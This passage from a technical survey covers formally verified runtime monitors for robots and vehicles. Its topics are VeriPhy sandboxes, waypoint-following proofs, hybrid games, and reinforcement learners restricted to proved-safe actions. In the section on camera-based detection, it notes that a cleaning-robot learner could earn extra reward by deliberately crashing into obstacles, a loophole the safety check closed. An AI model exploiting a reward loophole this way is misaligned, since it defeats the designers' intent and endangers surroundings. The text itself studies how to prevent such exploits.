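The program also runs a full garbage collection at the end of each cycle to free unused memory. CakeML manages memory automatically, and *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) warns that an allocation may trigger a collection that halts the whole program until it finishes. A badly timed pause could push a cycle past ε and set off the plant monitor. Collecting in every cycle makes the timing more predictable and adds little overhead because each cycle uses hardly any memory.

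The correctness theorem for this program assumes that the stop function eventually ends the loop. Under this assumption, the program changes nothing if the starting condition fails. If the condition holds, either the loop runs until the stop function ends it, or the plant monitor interrupts it the first time the monitor's verdict is not "true". In the first case, everything the program did matches a run of the sandbox with intervals. In the second, everything up to the last command matches a run of the sandbox.

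The proof of the compiler extends the theorem to the machine code, except that the program may also exit because it runs out of memory. If the loop stops normally, the end-to-end result guarantees that a safe real state corresponds to the machine's final state. The CakeML program stores each value as an interval with two equal bounds, so only one real state is possible as long as nothing overflows. With wide intervals the guarantee would be weak, because one safe state within an interval does not make the others safe.

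### What remains to be trusted

Storing values this way also means the theorem treats sensing as exact. Adding, subtracting and multiplying whole numbers creates no rounding error, so in a program like the robot's, intervals that start as single numbers widen only through overflow. The example of a distance between 5 and 6 centimetres therefore shows what VeriPhy's interval arithmetic can handle, but the generated program never receives such an interval. Bohrer and colleagues note that wider intervals could in principle represent sensor error.

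The difference would matter for their robot because its distance sensor can be wrong by 3 centimetres. A reading of 6 centimetres passes the check, but the obstacle may be only 3 centimetres away, which is too close for a full cycle at top speed. With an interval of 3 centimetres on each side of the reading, the check would pass only for readings of 8.5 centimetres or more.

The theorem also assumes that the external functions behave as specified in about 150 lines of HOL4. VeriPhy generates C templates for these functions, but the user has to fill in the calls to the actual drivers. If the distance driver returns a stale value, the robot may hit the wall even though every proof is correct. A verified driver would reduce this risk. Pancake, the language described in *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake*, is meant for such low-level code, and its verified compiler reuses the lower parts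 of the CakeML compiler.

Untrusted control software must not be able to write to the sandbox's memory. If it could, it might raise V or replace the stored distance, and the monitor would then use wrong values even though its code is correct. Bohrer and colleagues assume this isolation and cite other research on verifying it.

No theorem rules out the program running out of memory, either. If it does, the sandbox exits and can no longer stop the robot. Bohrer and colleagues suggest generating code that never allocates memory while it runs. For Pancake programs, the compiler's developers proved that a computed limit on stack space is enough.

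Real-arithmetic solving is another gap, because the proof checker accepts the arithmetic facts in a proof term without checking them. In *Verified Quadratic Virtual Substitution for Real Arithmetic*, Scharager, Cordwell and colleagues (2021) verified a quantifier elimination method for low-degree polynomials in Isabelle/HOL. They compared it on 378 problems with four existing tools, including Z3 and the Wolfram Engine, on which Mathematica runs. They found inconsistencies in some of them, which is a reason for caution. *A First Complete Algorithm for Real Quantifier Elimination in Isabelle/HOL* (2022) presents a verified method that is not limited to low degrees. When Bohrer and colleagues built VeriPhy, solvers that produce checkable proofs were available but too slow for large problems.

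The connection between Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 depends on a hand translation of the definitions, some of which had no direct counterpart in HOL4. A mistake in the translation could mean that the theorems in the two provers are about slightly different things. Bohrer and colleagues suggest automating the translation with OpenTheory, a format for exchanging definitions and proofs between such provers. The parser that reads the proof terms is also handwritten, but the checker prints the statement it has proved, so a person can compare it with the intended one.

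Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the cores of HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL, about 12,000 lines of well-tested code, and the compiler's mathematical description of the processor.

### A later chain for floating-point numbers

VeriPhy uses whole numbers, which are easy to reason about, but much control software uses floating-point numbers. *HELIX* (Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues, 2026) verifies the translation of a floating-point check. The example is the ground robot's stopping-distance formula, which Franchetti and colleagues compiled with SPIRAL. SPIRAL still chooses the optimisations, but the proof assistant Coq now checks each rewriting step against a proved lemma.

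Zaliva and colleagues allow the compiled check to stop the robot unnecessarily, but it must never return "safe" when the exact formula returns "unsafe". To guarantee this, they limit the inputs, for example to speeds of up to 20 metres per second and coordinates within 5 kilometres of the origin. Within these limits, rounding can change one side of the inequality by at most 2 × 10⁻¹³ metres and the other by at most 9.1 × 10⁻¹³. The check passes only if the distance exceeds the required distance by more than the sum of these two error bounds, which is about a hundredth of the width of an atom.

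A fixed margin requires less computation during operation than intervals do, but it is valid only within the assumed limits. VeriPhy does not need such limits because it detects overflow as it happens.

HELIX ends one step earlier than VeriPhy, at the intermediate language LLVM IR. Zaliva and colleagues know of no verified compiler from LLVM IR to machine code. HELIX's theorem also covers only the distance check, while VeriPhy's covers the whole loop, including the fallback and the plant monitor.

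### On the robot and in simulation

Bohrer and colleagues generated sandboxes for the corridor robot, for a train controller and for a vehicle that controls its acceleration. They tested the corridor robot's sandbox on a GoPiGo3, an inexpensive robot with a Raspberry Pi computer, two motors and a laser distance sensor. The sensor has a range of about 2 metres indoors and detects obstacles about 94 percent of the time. The motors accept speeds of up to 25 centimetres per second in either direction.

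One cycle took between 180 and 220 milliseconds, hence the choice of ε. Most of that time went to communication with the distance sensor, whose driver was available only in Python, rather than to the monitors.

The real robot can't stop instantly. It rolls about 2.5 centimetres when stopping from top speed, so Bohrer and colleagues included this margin in the sensed distance to make the robot behave almost like the model. The approach works because the robot is slow compared with its braking power. A faster vehicle would need a model that includes braking.

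In each test the robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove straight towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 centimetres per second. The tests used two untrusted controllers. Controller A kept a constant speed while that was safe and then stopped, so it never violated the controller monitor. Controller B started the same way but jumped to top speed near the obstacle and kept going.

With controller B, the fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. The 2 centimetres in between are roughly the robot's stopping distance. Bohrer and colleagues attribute the final gap to the safety margin of about 3 centimetres they allowed for sensor and motor errors.

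They do not comment on the difference between 4.6 centimetres and the threshold of 5.5, but a check that runs only once per cycle would explain it. At top speed the robot covers 4.5 to 5.5 centimetres between two checks. If it is 9.6 centimetres away at one check, it may continue, and 200 milliseconds later it is 4.6 centimetres away. The threshold ensures that this next check comes in time, not that the fallback begins at exactly 5.5 centimetres. The sensor's possible error of 3 centimetres is also much larger than the 0.9-centimetre difference.

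Bohrer and colleagues moved the obstacle in further runs on the real robot. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed and stopped close to the obstacle's final position. When the obstacle approached, the robot stopped before reaching it. A monitor for the exact trajectory would have failed in both cases, because the model contains only stationary obstacles.

The simulation used the same top speed, cycle time and starting distance. It added conditions that are harder to arrange in a corridor: small and large sensor disturbances, and a malicious obstacle that tries to cause a collision. The simulated robot remained safe under small disturbances, which did not violate the plant monitor, but large disturbances and the malicious obstacle violated the monitor.

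The evidence for the plant monitor comes mainly from these simulated runs. According to the paper's text, the monitors detected plant violations both in simulation and on the real robot, but the plot for the real robot marks only a controller violation. The paper is also inconsistent about the outcome of the simulated runs with plant violations. According to the text, the fallback kept the robot safe, but the plot's caption describes these runs as collisions caused by the environment. Either outcome is compatible with the theorem, which does not cover what happens after the plant monitor detects a violation.

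## A robot that follows waypoints: keeping checks usable for curved motion

The corridor robot drives in a straight line, sets its speed directly and stops almost at once. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) applied VeriPhy to a vehicle that, like a car, steers, needs time to change its speed and never follows a planned curve exactly.

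A separate program, the planner, supplies the route as a series of waypoints. Each waypoint has a position, a curvature k for the path to it, and a minimum and maximum speed on arrival, vl and vh. The robot drives straight if k is 0 and otherwise follows an arc of radius 1/|k|. Roboticists call such routes of lines and arcs Dubins paths. In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues model a version of the task in which the vehicle must also arrive with a given heading.

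Bohrer and colleagues chose waypoints over obstacles because a proof about collisions needs assumptions about how many obstacles there are and how they move. Their proof covers only following the route and assumes that the planner chooses one free of obstacles, so the monitors will not detect a route that goes through a wall.

### The route as a band

As with the two aircraft, the vehicle stays at the origin and faces along the x-axis, while the waypoint (x, y) moves towards it:

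```
ctrl:   (x, y) := *; [vl, vh] := *; k := *; ?Feas;  a := *; ?Go
plant:  t := 0; {v′ = a, y′ = −k·v·x, x′ = v·(k·y − 1),
                 t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
```

The controller picks a waypoint, its speed limits and a curvature k, and the test Feas checks whether the robot could physically carry out that plan. The controller then picks an acceleration a, which has to pass Go. During the motion, relative to the robot, the waypoint circles the point (0, 1/k), the centre of the robot's turn, or moves straight toward the robot if k is 0.

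No real vehicle would hit the waypoint exactly, so the model has a tolerance ε. The robot has arrived when it is within ε of the waypoint, and the arc becomes a band that extends ε to each side. The waypoint lies in the band if its distance from the centre of the turn differs from the radius by less than ε. Squaring the distances and multiplying by k turns this into a condition without roots or divisions:

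`|k(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε`

For a straight line, the condition reduces to |y| < ε. The modelled motion never changes the left side of the condition, because the waypoint stays the same distance from the centre of the turn. A waypoint that starts in the band therefore stays there.

Feas consists of this band condition and a few simpler ones. The waypoint must be ahead of the robot, the radius of the turn must be at least ε, and the two speed limits must be far enough apart that the robot can't go from one to the other in one control cycle.

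### Slowing down in time

Let A be the greatest acceleration, B the greatest deceleration and T the longest control cycle. The safety theorem is

```
A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ ε > 0 ∧ J
  → [(ctrl; plant)*]( ‖(x, y)‖ ≤ ε → vl ≤ v ≤ vh )
```

where ‖(x, y)‖ is the distance to the waypoint. Whenever the robot is within ε of the waypoint, its speed is within the limits. The limits don't apply on the way there.

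The loop invariant J requires the waypoint to lie in the band and the robot to have enough distance left to correct its speed. For the upper limit, this means

`v ≤ vh  ∨  (1 + |k|ε)²·(v² − vh²)/(2B) + ε ≤ max(|x|, |y|)`

The fraction is the distance the robot needs to brake from v to vh. The robot has to finish braking at the edge of the goal region, so the condition adds ε. The factor in front accounts for the band's inner edge being shorter than its outer edge. The right side uses the larger of the two coordinates, which is never more than the true distance, so the estimate is conservative. A similar condition with A in place of B ensures that a slow robot can still reach vl.

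When the robot is within ε of the waypoint, the right side of the inequality is at most ε, so the inequality can hold only if v ≤ vh. J therefore implies the safety condition. That condition does not mention the path, but J holds after every round, so the proof also shows that the robot stays in the band.

Go applies the same inequality one cycle ahead. Unless the speed stays at or below vh for the whole cycle, the acceleration has to satisfy

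`(1 + |k|ε)²·( vT + aT²/2 + ((v + aT)² − vh²)/(2B) ) + ε ≤ max(|x|, |y|)`

Suppose a car is driving straight at 10 metres per second towards a waypoint 17 metres away, where the upper speed limit is 5. It can brake at 4 metres per second squared, T is half a second and ε is 1 metre. If the car holds its speed (a = 0), it covers 5 metres in the next cycle and then needs 9.4 metres to slow to the limit. Adding the tolerance gives 15.4 metres, which is less than 17, so the command passes. With a = 2 the total is 18.25 metres, so the command fails.

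VeriPhy derives the controller monitor from Feas and Go and replaces rejected commands with braking at the maximum rate. Full braking would fail Go close to a waypoint with a minimum speed above zero. The fallback can then satisfy Go only if the controller also chooses new speed limits or a new waypoint, which the model allows in every round. The plant monitor uses the next readings to check that the waypoint is still in the band and that the robot still has room to correct its speed.

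### How wide to make the band

The plant monitor would fail in ordinary driving if the tolerance were only a few centimetres, much as the water tank's exact monitor fails at the slightest sensor error. With a tolerance of 5 metres it would rarely fail, but the theorem would guarantee only that the robot stays within a strip 10 metres wide, and the planner would have to keep that whole strip free of obstacles. The robot would also count as having arrived while still 5 metres from its waypoint.

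A wider band relaxes the plant monitor but makes the controller monitor stricter, because ε also appears in the braking inequality. On a curve with a 10-metre radius, the car in the example needs 18.4 metres at constant speed if ε is 1 metre, and 37.3 metres if ε is 5 metres. The factor (1 + |k|ε)² can't exceed 4, because the radius is at least ε.

Applying the speed limits only at the waypoint also reduces false alarms, because a robot far from its goal may drive faster or slower than the limits as long as it can correct its speed in time. Bohrer and colleagues chose this approach even though it made the proof harder.

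The tolerance has to cover both actuator error and physics that the model leaves out. An engineer could widen it for sensor error, but the theorem assumes perfect sensing and does not determine how much to add. Mitsch and Platzer's method for the two aircraft handles sensor error explicitly.

### Proving that the goal stays within reach

A robot that never moves can't break a speed limit at a waypoint it never reaches. A safety proof alone therefore can't show whether the tests in the model are so strict that they leave the robot stuck. Bohrer and colleagues rule this out with a liveness theorem, which says that the robot can still reach its goal. Under the same assumptions as before:

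```
[(ctrl; plant)*]( v > 0 ∧ x > 0 →
    ⟨(a := *; ?Go; plant)*⟩( ‖(x, y)‖ ≤ ε ∧ vl ≤ v ≤ vh ) )
```

The box covers everything the robot may have done so far. The diamond means that from any resulting state, some sequence of permitted accelerations takes the robot to the current waypoint at a permitted speed.

The proof gives such a sequence. A robot that is too slow accelerates at A, one that is too fast brakes at B, and one within the limits keeps its speed. The proof needs a quantity that keeps decreasing. While the robot corrects its speed, this is the gap to the nearer limit. Afterwards it is x² + y² − ε², which falls at a rate of 2vx as long as the waypoint is ahead. Because the waypoint lies in the band, the robot's arc passes within ε of it, where the quantity drops below zero.

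The theorem shows that the control envelope allows a way to reach the goal, but an untrusted controller might not take it. The condition v > 0 also excludes a robot that the fallback has stopped, and x > 0 excludes one that has driven past its waypoint.

Proving liveness took more work than proving safety, even though the liveness proof reuses the invariant J. It required 589 user interactions and 225,607 automatic steps in KeYmaera X, compared with 279 and 53,883 for safety. People had to find the invariants and decreasing quantities. Both proofs leave A, B, T and ε as symbols, so they also hold for vehicles with other values.

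### Three courses in a driving simulator

Bohrer and colleagues tested the monitors in AirSim, a simulator with its own detailed vehicle physics, which they only partly knew. They set ε to 1 metre to stress the controllers. They used one bang-bang controller, which switches between steering hard left and hard right, and three versions of a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which steers more strongly the further the car is from its planned position and heading. Amateur drivers also steered the simulated car for comparison.

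The course Rect has medium turns, Turns has tight ones for low speeds, and Clover has wide curves for high speeds:

| Course | Driver | Average speed (m/s) | Controller monitor failures | Plant monitor failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rect | bang-bang | 4.3 | 0.5% | 36.8% |
| Rect | PD1 | 6.32 | 0.1% | 8.23% |
| Rect | PD2 | 7.16 | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Rect | PD3 | 12.6 | 0.19% | 14% |
| Rect | human | 9.92 | 1.14% | 41.3% |
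| Turns | bang-bang | 3.78 | 1.0% | 18.6% |
| Turns | PD1 | 3.95 | 1.0% | 3.95% |
| Turns | PD2 | 4.43 | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| Turns | PD3 | 4.69 | 4.7% | 11% |
| Turns | human | 9.66 | 3.61% | 21.1% |
| Clover | bang-bang | did not finish | – | – |
| Clover | PD1 to PD3 | 29.5 | about 0.2% | 66% |
| Clover | human | 28.9 | 0.29% | 48% |

The controller monitor rarely failed, so the proved envelope left enough room for ordinary driving. The plant monitor failed far more often. Bohrer and colleagues attribute this to the difference between AirSim's physics and the simpler physics of the model, in which a car can change its curvature instantly. Bang-bang control's rough steering increased the failures, and on Rect and Turns the faster PD controllers failed more often than the slower ones. On Clover, Bohrer and colleagues attribute the failures to tracking error, the car's drift from its planned path.

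The band condition is also sensitive to heading, which may have contributed. If a car is 50 metres from a waypoint on a straight segment and points 1.2 degrees to one side, the waypoint is more than 1 metre off the car's axis, and the check fails.

Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. That is true of the PD controllers on Rect and Turns, but on Clover the plant monitor failed in two thirds of the checks. They report no safety violations in any run. This probably doesn't mean that the car always stayed in its band, since leaving the band is one cause of plant monitor failures. The fallback also probably intervened less often than the failure rates suggest, because a car that brakes fully after two out of three checks would be unlikely to average 29.5 metres per second. At the time of publication, they were still preparing to use the monitors on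 a physical vehicle.

If checks fail often, the system can respond to failures less drastically. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2021) check short-term and long-term safety separately. The car may temporarily violate the long-term condition, as long as it remains safe in the short term and a fallback controller that plans ahead brings it back within that condition. They tested this design in a racing simulator.

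### Proofs that contain a strategy

A box formula treats the controller's and the environment's choices alike, so its proof does not single out a good action for the controller, and VeriPhy's users have to supply the fallback themselves. Bohrer's later work with Platzer replaces the hybrid program with a hybrid game, in which each choice belongs to one of two players, Angel (the controller) or Demon (the environment). Proving safety then means proving that Angel can keep the system safe whatever Demon does.

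An ordinary proof may show that a winning strategy exists without giving a way to compute it. *Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) presents a logic, constructive differential game logic, in which every proof that a player can win corresponds to a strategy that a computer can carry out. Bohrer and Platzer (2020), in *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games*, illustrate it with a cart that the two players push or pull from opposite sides:

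```
( (L := −1 ∪ L := 1); (R := −1 ∪ R := 1)ᵈ;
  {x′ = L + R & xl ≤ x ≤ xr} )*
```

The raised d gives the choice of R to Angel, and Demon makes all the other choices. Angel tries to keep the cart where it started. In the proof, she answers every L with the opposite R, so the forces cancel. Replacing her choice with `R := −L` turns the game into an ordinary hybrid program, and Bohrer and Platzer prove that this replacement preserves what the strategy achieves. VeriPhy accepts only hybrid programs, so the translation would in principle let it handle games too.

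The same proof also determines what to monitor. While Demon moves, Angel only checks that he follows the rules, which here require that L is −1 or 1 and that the cart stays between xl and xr. These checks replace a plant monitor. If a monitor derived from a proof is too strict, an engineer can revise the proof to rely on weaker assumptions and derive a more permissive monitor from it.

At first, people had to write such proofs by hand in a low-level calculus. Bohrer and Platzer then developed Kaisar, a proof language with a checking tool (*Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2021). They rewrote the waypoint proof in Kaisar, but they evaluated it by counting lines of proof and did not run a robot. Bohrer's doctoral thesis, *Practical End-to-End Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), describes the tool that generates code from these proofs. On the project page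 *Constructive Hybrid Games in Game Logic*, Bohrer credits the game-based tools with more robust implementations and a wider range of models, but gives no measurements.

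## An adaptive cruise controller that learns inside a proved envelope

The controllers in the waypoint experiments followed rules written by people. In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Over many trials it develops a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state to maximize long-term reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the learner avoids accidents while exploring or that the finished policy is safe.

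Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, let the learner choose only among actions that a proved dL model allows. The learner then finds out which of the actions proved safe are useful. They call the method justified speculative control and tried it on a simulated adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to that of the car in front, the leader. They and others extended the method up to 2021, still using small simulated tasks and the learning algorithms of those years.

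### When the follower may close the gap

The model describes the two cars by the gap g between them and the rate v at which the gap changes. A negative v means that the follower is catching up. The controller sets the relative acceleration a to one of three values:

```
ctrl:   a := A
        ∪  (?( g + vT − BT²/2 ≥ (v − BT)²/(2A) ); a := −B)
        ∪  (?(v = 0); a := 0)
plant:  t := 0; {g′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}
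```

The value A makes the gap grow, as when the follower brakes, and −B makes it shrink. The safety condition is g ≥ 0.

If the follower is catching up, it can do no better than choose A. The closing speed then falls to zero after |v|/A seconds, and the gap shrinks by v²/(2A) in that time. The follower can therefore still avoid a collision if

`g ≥ v²/(2A)`

This is the loop invariant. Under A, the difference between the two sides stays constant, so the follower may always choose A. Under −B, the difference grows while the cars are moving apart and shrinks once they are getting closer, so it is lowest at the start or end of a cycle. The invariant already holds at the start, so the controller only has to test the end. After T seconds the gap is g + vT − BT²/2 and its rate of change is v − BT. Substituting these into the invariant gives the test in the model.

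In this example, A is 2 metres per second squared, B is 1 metre per second squared, and T is 1 second. The follower is 20 metres behind the leader and closing at 6 metres per second. If it chooses −B, after one second the gap is 13.5 metres and the closing speed is 7 metres per second. The follower then needs 12.25 metres to stop closing in, so the action passes the test. If it started 18 metres behind at the same closing speed, the action would leave only 11.5 metres and fail the test. If the car carried out the action anyway, it would hit the leader at about 1.7 metres per second even if it then braked as hard as it could.

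At 18 metres, A is the only action left, because the model allows a = 0 only when the gap is constant. Keeping the closing speed at 6 metres per second for another second would also be safe, since it would leave 12 metres and 9 are enough. But the model has no branch for this option, so the learner can never discover it.

The controller sets the relative acceleration directly, which assumes that the leader's acceleration is known exactly in advance. If the leader brakes unexpectedly, the next reading will not fit the model.

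### The learning loop

ModelPlex derives a controller monitor CM and a model monitor MM from the proved model. Justified speculative control inserts them into an ordinary learning loop:

```
prev := curr := start;  u := do nothing
while curr is not a final state:
    if MM(prev, u, curr):
        u := choose({a : CM(a, curr)})
    else:
        u := choose(all actions)
    prev := curr
    curr := result of u in prev
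    update(prev, u, curr)
```

In the learning algorithm, `choose` picks an action, sometimes at random to explore, and `update` records what happened. The monitors don't depend on how either works, so an engineer can use any reinforcement learning algorithm.

As long as the last step fits the model, the learner picks from the actions that pass the controller monitor. When a step does not fit, the loop lifts this restriction and the learner may try actions that the model forbids, which is the speculation in the method's name. The proof no longer covers the situation, so an action that is safe in the model may not be safe in reality. The slides for Fulton and Platzer's talk show a case where the model predicts a safe path but the real path leads into the obstacle.

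The earlier sandboxes respond to a failed model check with a fallback, which is often the better choice for a real car. Braking tends to help even when the model is slightly wrong, whereas a learner that tries arbitrary actions when the physics becomes unfamiliar may cause an accident. In a simulation, crashes do no harm and the learner can learn from them.

### Safety during and after learning

The theorem assumes that the dL formula A → [(ctrl; plant)*]S is valid, where A now stands for the starting condition and S for safety. It also assumes that learning starts in a state that satisfies A and that the environment is modelled accurately, meaning that whenever the modelled controller allows an action, the modelled plant can produce the state that really follows. Under these assumptions, every state that the learner reaches satisfies S, from the first random attempt onwards.

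As in the earlier cases, the proof shows that each step preserves the loop invariant. The physics has to match the model only after permitted actions, because the learner never takes any others.

After training, an engineer extracts a policy from the learner's records. The theorem extends to this policy if the engineer also supplies a fallback policy known to be safe. The fallback is useful in any states the learner never visited, because the records don't distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones there.

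The theorem also requires the model monitor to pass every step that the model allows. An overly strict monitor cannot endanger safety in the sandboxes, but here a failed check lifts the restriction on the learner. If the check always failed, the learner would be free to crash even if the model were perfect. The monitor is certain to meet this requirement only if each step of its derivation gives an equivalent formula.

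On a real car, sensor noise would make the monitor's exact equations fail in almost every cycle, so the learner would hardly ever be restricted. An engineer would first have to add bounded sensor error to the model, as Mitsch and Platzer did for the two aircraft.

### Turning the monitor into a reward

A monitor that returns only true or false doesn't show a learner outside the model how to get back. Fulton and Platzer therefore turned the monitor's result into a number, which their overview *Safe AI for CPS* (2018) describes as the error between what the model predicted and what the sensors observed. While the model monitor fails, the learner gets more reward for a smaller error.

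For the cruise control, the relevant part of the monitor consists of two equations, where t is the time since the last reading:

```
g⁺ = g + v·t + a·t²/2
v⁺ = v + a·t
```

A simple measure adds up the absolute differences between the left and right sides. In the example that starts 20 metres behind the leader, the model predicts a gap of 13.5 metres and a rate of −7. If the sensors measure 11.5 metres and −7, the error is 2 and the reward could be −2. A failed inequality could add the amount by which it fails, such as 0.1 if the controller runs a tenth of a second late. The engineer would have to choose weights to combine errors in metres with errors in seconds.

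The car can be unsafe even when the error is small. At a gap of 11.5 metres and a closing speed of 7, the invariant no longer holds, because the follower needs 12.25 metres. If the follower now brakes as hard as it can and the physics returns to normal, the model monitor passes in the next cycle and the error is zero, but the cars will still collide. Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that the safety guarantee is lost outside the model unless the deviations are bounded. If the bound had been known, a prediction monitor could have rejected the acceleration beforehand.

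### Collisions in the simulated traffic

Fulton and Platzer used Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods. It keeps a table with an entry for each combination of state and action. Each entry estimates the immediate reward plus future rewards, which count for less the later they come. The table has to be finite, so the simulation divided gaps and speeds into steps.

They trained one learner with the monitors and one without, then ran each extracted policy from every possible starting state. They left out states from which even the hardest braking would have ended in a crash. That left 12,848 states. A run could end in a crash, in the follower losing the leader because it braked too much, or in steady following. In a second experiment, the simulation reduced the gap by 2 units in 5 percent of the steps, which violates the model:

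| Environment | Training steps | Crashes, with monitors | Steady, with monitors | Crashes, without | Steady, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| as modelled | 1,000 | 0 | 289 | 10,644 | 42 |
| as modelled | 10,000 | 0 | 310 | 10,462 | 95 |
| as modelled | 100,000 | 0 | 473 | 10,492 | 72 |
| disturbed | 1,000 | 3 | 306 | 10,950 | 153 |
| disturbed | 10,000 | 7 | 339 | 10,546 | 87 |
| disturbed | 100,000 | 5 | 484 | 10,561 | 45 |

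The theorem predicts the zero crash counts. A controller that always chose A would also never crash, so the number of steady runs is more informative. After 100,000 steps in the modelled environment, the restricted learner followed the leader steadily from 473 states and the unrestricted one from 72. But those 473 states are less than 4 percent of the total, and from nearly all the others the restricted learner lost the leader. The paper's text states that the restricted learner fell behind less often than the unrestricted one, but the table shows that it fell behind more than five times as often.

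The unrestricted learner is also a weak baseline. It still crashed from more than 80 percent of the states after 100,000 steps and had hardly improved since the first 1,000. The experiment supports the claim that the monitors prevent crashes, but it provides little evidence of how well a restricted learner can master a task.

Fulton and Platzer attribute all the crashes in the disturbed environment to the injected faults. A sudden loss of 2 metres can break the invariant in a single step, as in the example with the 11.5-metre gap.

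A third experiment tested the reward for returning to the model. With disturbances in 5 percent of the steps, the original method crashed from 3 states and the version with the extra reward from 2. The counts were 18 and 16 with disturbances in 25 percent of the steps, and 41 and 34 with disturbances in 50 percent. The extra reward seems to help when disturbances are frequent, but there is only one count for each setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

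### Several models, all but one of them wrong

Justified speculative control has no guarantee to offer once its only model has failed. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, by the same two researchers, starts with a finite set of proved models, each with its own two monitors. In every cycle the program does two things:

1. It removes each model whose model monitor rejects the last step.
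2. It lets the learner choose among the actions that pass the controller monitors of all remaining models.

In the cruise control, for example, the brakes and engine may respond more weakly than expected, so v′ = p·a, where p is unknown. Suppose p is either 1 or 0.5, and the follower is again 20 metres behind and catching up at 6 metres per second. The model with p = 1 allows −B, as calculated before. With p = 0.5, one second of −B would leave a gap of 13.75 metres, but the follower would need more than 21 metres to stop closing in with the weaker brakes. The program therefore forbids −B, and the follower chooses A.

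The first model predicts that after one second the gap will be 15 metres and the closing speed 4 metres per second, while the second predicts 14.5 metres and 5 metres per second. If the sensors then report 15 and 4, the program drops the second model and its stricter limits. The learner can eliminate wrong models faster by preferring safe actions for which the models make different predictions.

The safety theorem also assumes that one of the models in the initial set is accurate. That model never fails its own monitor, so it stays in the set, and the learner takes only actions that it allows. However wrong the other models are, they can only make the learner too cautious, not unsafe. A single false alarm could remove the accurate model permanently, so here too each model monitor has to pass every step that its model allows.

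By a second theorem, the set almost certainly shrinks to the accurate model in the long run. This requires that, for each wrong model, every state has an action that is safe according to all the models and would prove that model wrong. The learner must also choose such actions often enough.

Choosing an action that rules out some model is not always the best strategy. In one counterexample, a program may set x to 0 or 1 only once, and x then changes at a rate of 0, 5 or x, depending on the model. If the true rate is 0, setting x to 0 rules out the rate 5 but doesn't distinguish the other two, because both keep x at 0. Setting x to 1 distinguishes all three.

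Proving each hand-written model separately would take a lot of work, so Fulton and Platzer wrote transformations that change a model and its proof together. One replaces unknown parameters with measured values, another adds a disturbance to the differential equations and adjusts the controller's tests, and a third turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. A fourth derives linear differential equations from recorded data and produces a controller and a safety proof for them. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) also deals with unknown dynamics, as in the train example below.

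In the cruise control experiment, the simulation picked a new response factor for each of 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps. The learner with several models never violated the safety condition, while justified speculative control crashed 204 times during training. The learner with several models also collected much more reward.

In a second simulation, a car crossed an intersection with another car in it and then had to avoid a pedestrian who might step onto a crosswalk. The program restored all the models when the car moved on to the second task, because the observations at the intersection contain no information about the pedestrian. In both simulations, Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand, so VeriPhy's guarantees for machine code do not apply.

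If observations refute every model in the set, the theorem's assumption was false. Fulton and Platzer suggest using an unproved model in that case, but only as a last resort.

### Positions from a camera image

In all these experiments, the monitors received exact positions and speeds from the simulator. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact positions with positions that a neural network finds in an image. Each cycle has four steps:

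1. The learner looks at the whole image and proposes an action.
2. An object detector finds the positions of the objects that matter for safety. In the driving tasks, separate sensors supply speed and heading.
3. The controller monitor checks the action against these values.
4. If the action fails, the program replaces it with a random one from those that pass.

The detector needs little preparation. Hunt and colleagues took one picture of each object and one of the background, pasted the objects in random places and trained the detector on the resulting images. It doesn't have to recognise objects that only affect the reward. In one of the games, the player collects X's and avoids O's, and the detector detects only the player and the O's. The learner learns about the X's from the image and the reward.

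The program replaces an unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one. This makes the result of proposing an unsafe action less predictable, so Hunt and colleagues expect the learner to avoid proposing them. If the program always substituted the same safe action, the two would have identical effects and the learner would have no reason to avoid the unsafe one.

They prove that the restriction reduces reward only as much as safety requires. They treat the replacement of unsafe actions as part of the environment, so every policy is safe in the changed environment. The best policy there earns as much as the best safe policy in the original one. The learner may still propose unsafe actions after training, so the check has to stay in place.

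The comparison used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without the check. The 2020 preprint by Hunt and colleagues gives these medians from at least four training runs:

| Task | Unsafe actions, PPO alone | Unsafe actions, with check | Final reward, PPO alone | Final reward, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's and O's | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
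| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning up | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the cleaning task, a robot earns reward for picking up messes. If it hits an obstacle, new messes replace the obstacle, so a learner can earn extra reward by crashing into obstacles and cleaning up the messes. The check made this impossible without changing the reward. Neither learner did well at reaching the goal or cleaning up, so the similar rewards in those two tasks mean only that the check did not make a poor result much worse.

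### How wrong the detector may be

The main objection to all these guarantees is that they depend on the monitor receiving an accurate state. If the cruise controller's sensor reads 20 metres when the true gap is 18, the monitor accepts an acceleration that makes a collision unavoidable. The Landshark robot hit a traffic cone for the same reason, after an attacker sent it false GPS signals.

Hunt and colleagues answer the objection with an assumption: every detected position lies within a known distance of the true one. The model can then include a safety margin. For a robot at speed v that approaches an obstacle at a detected distance d, with braking power B and a cycle time of up to T, an acceleration a has to satisfy

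`2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2vT)`

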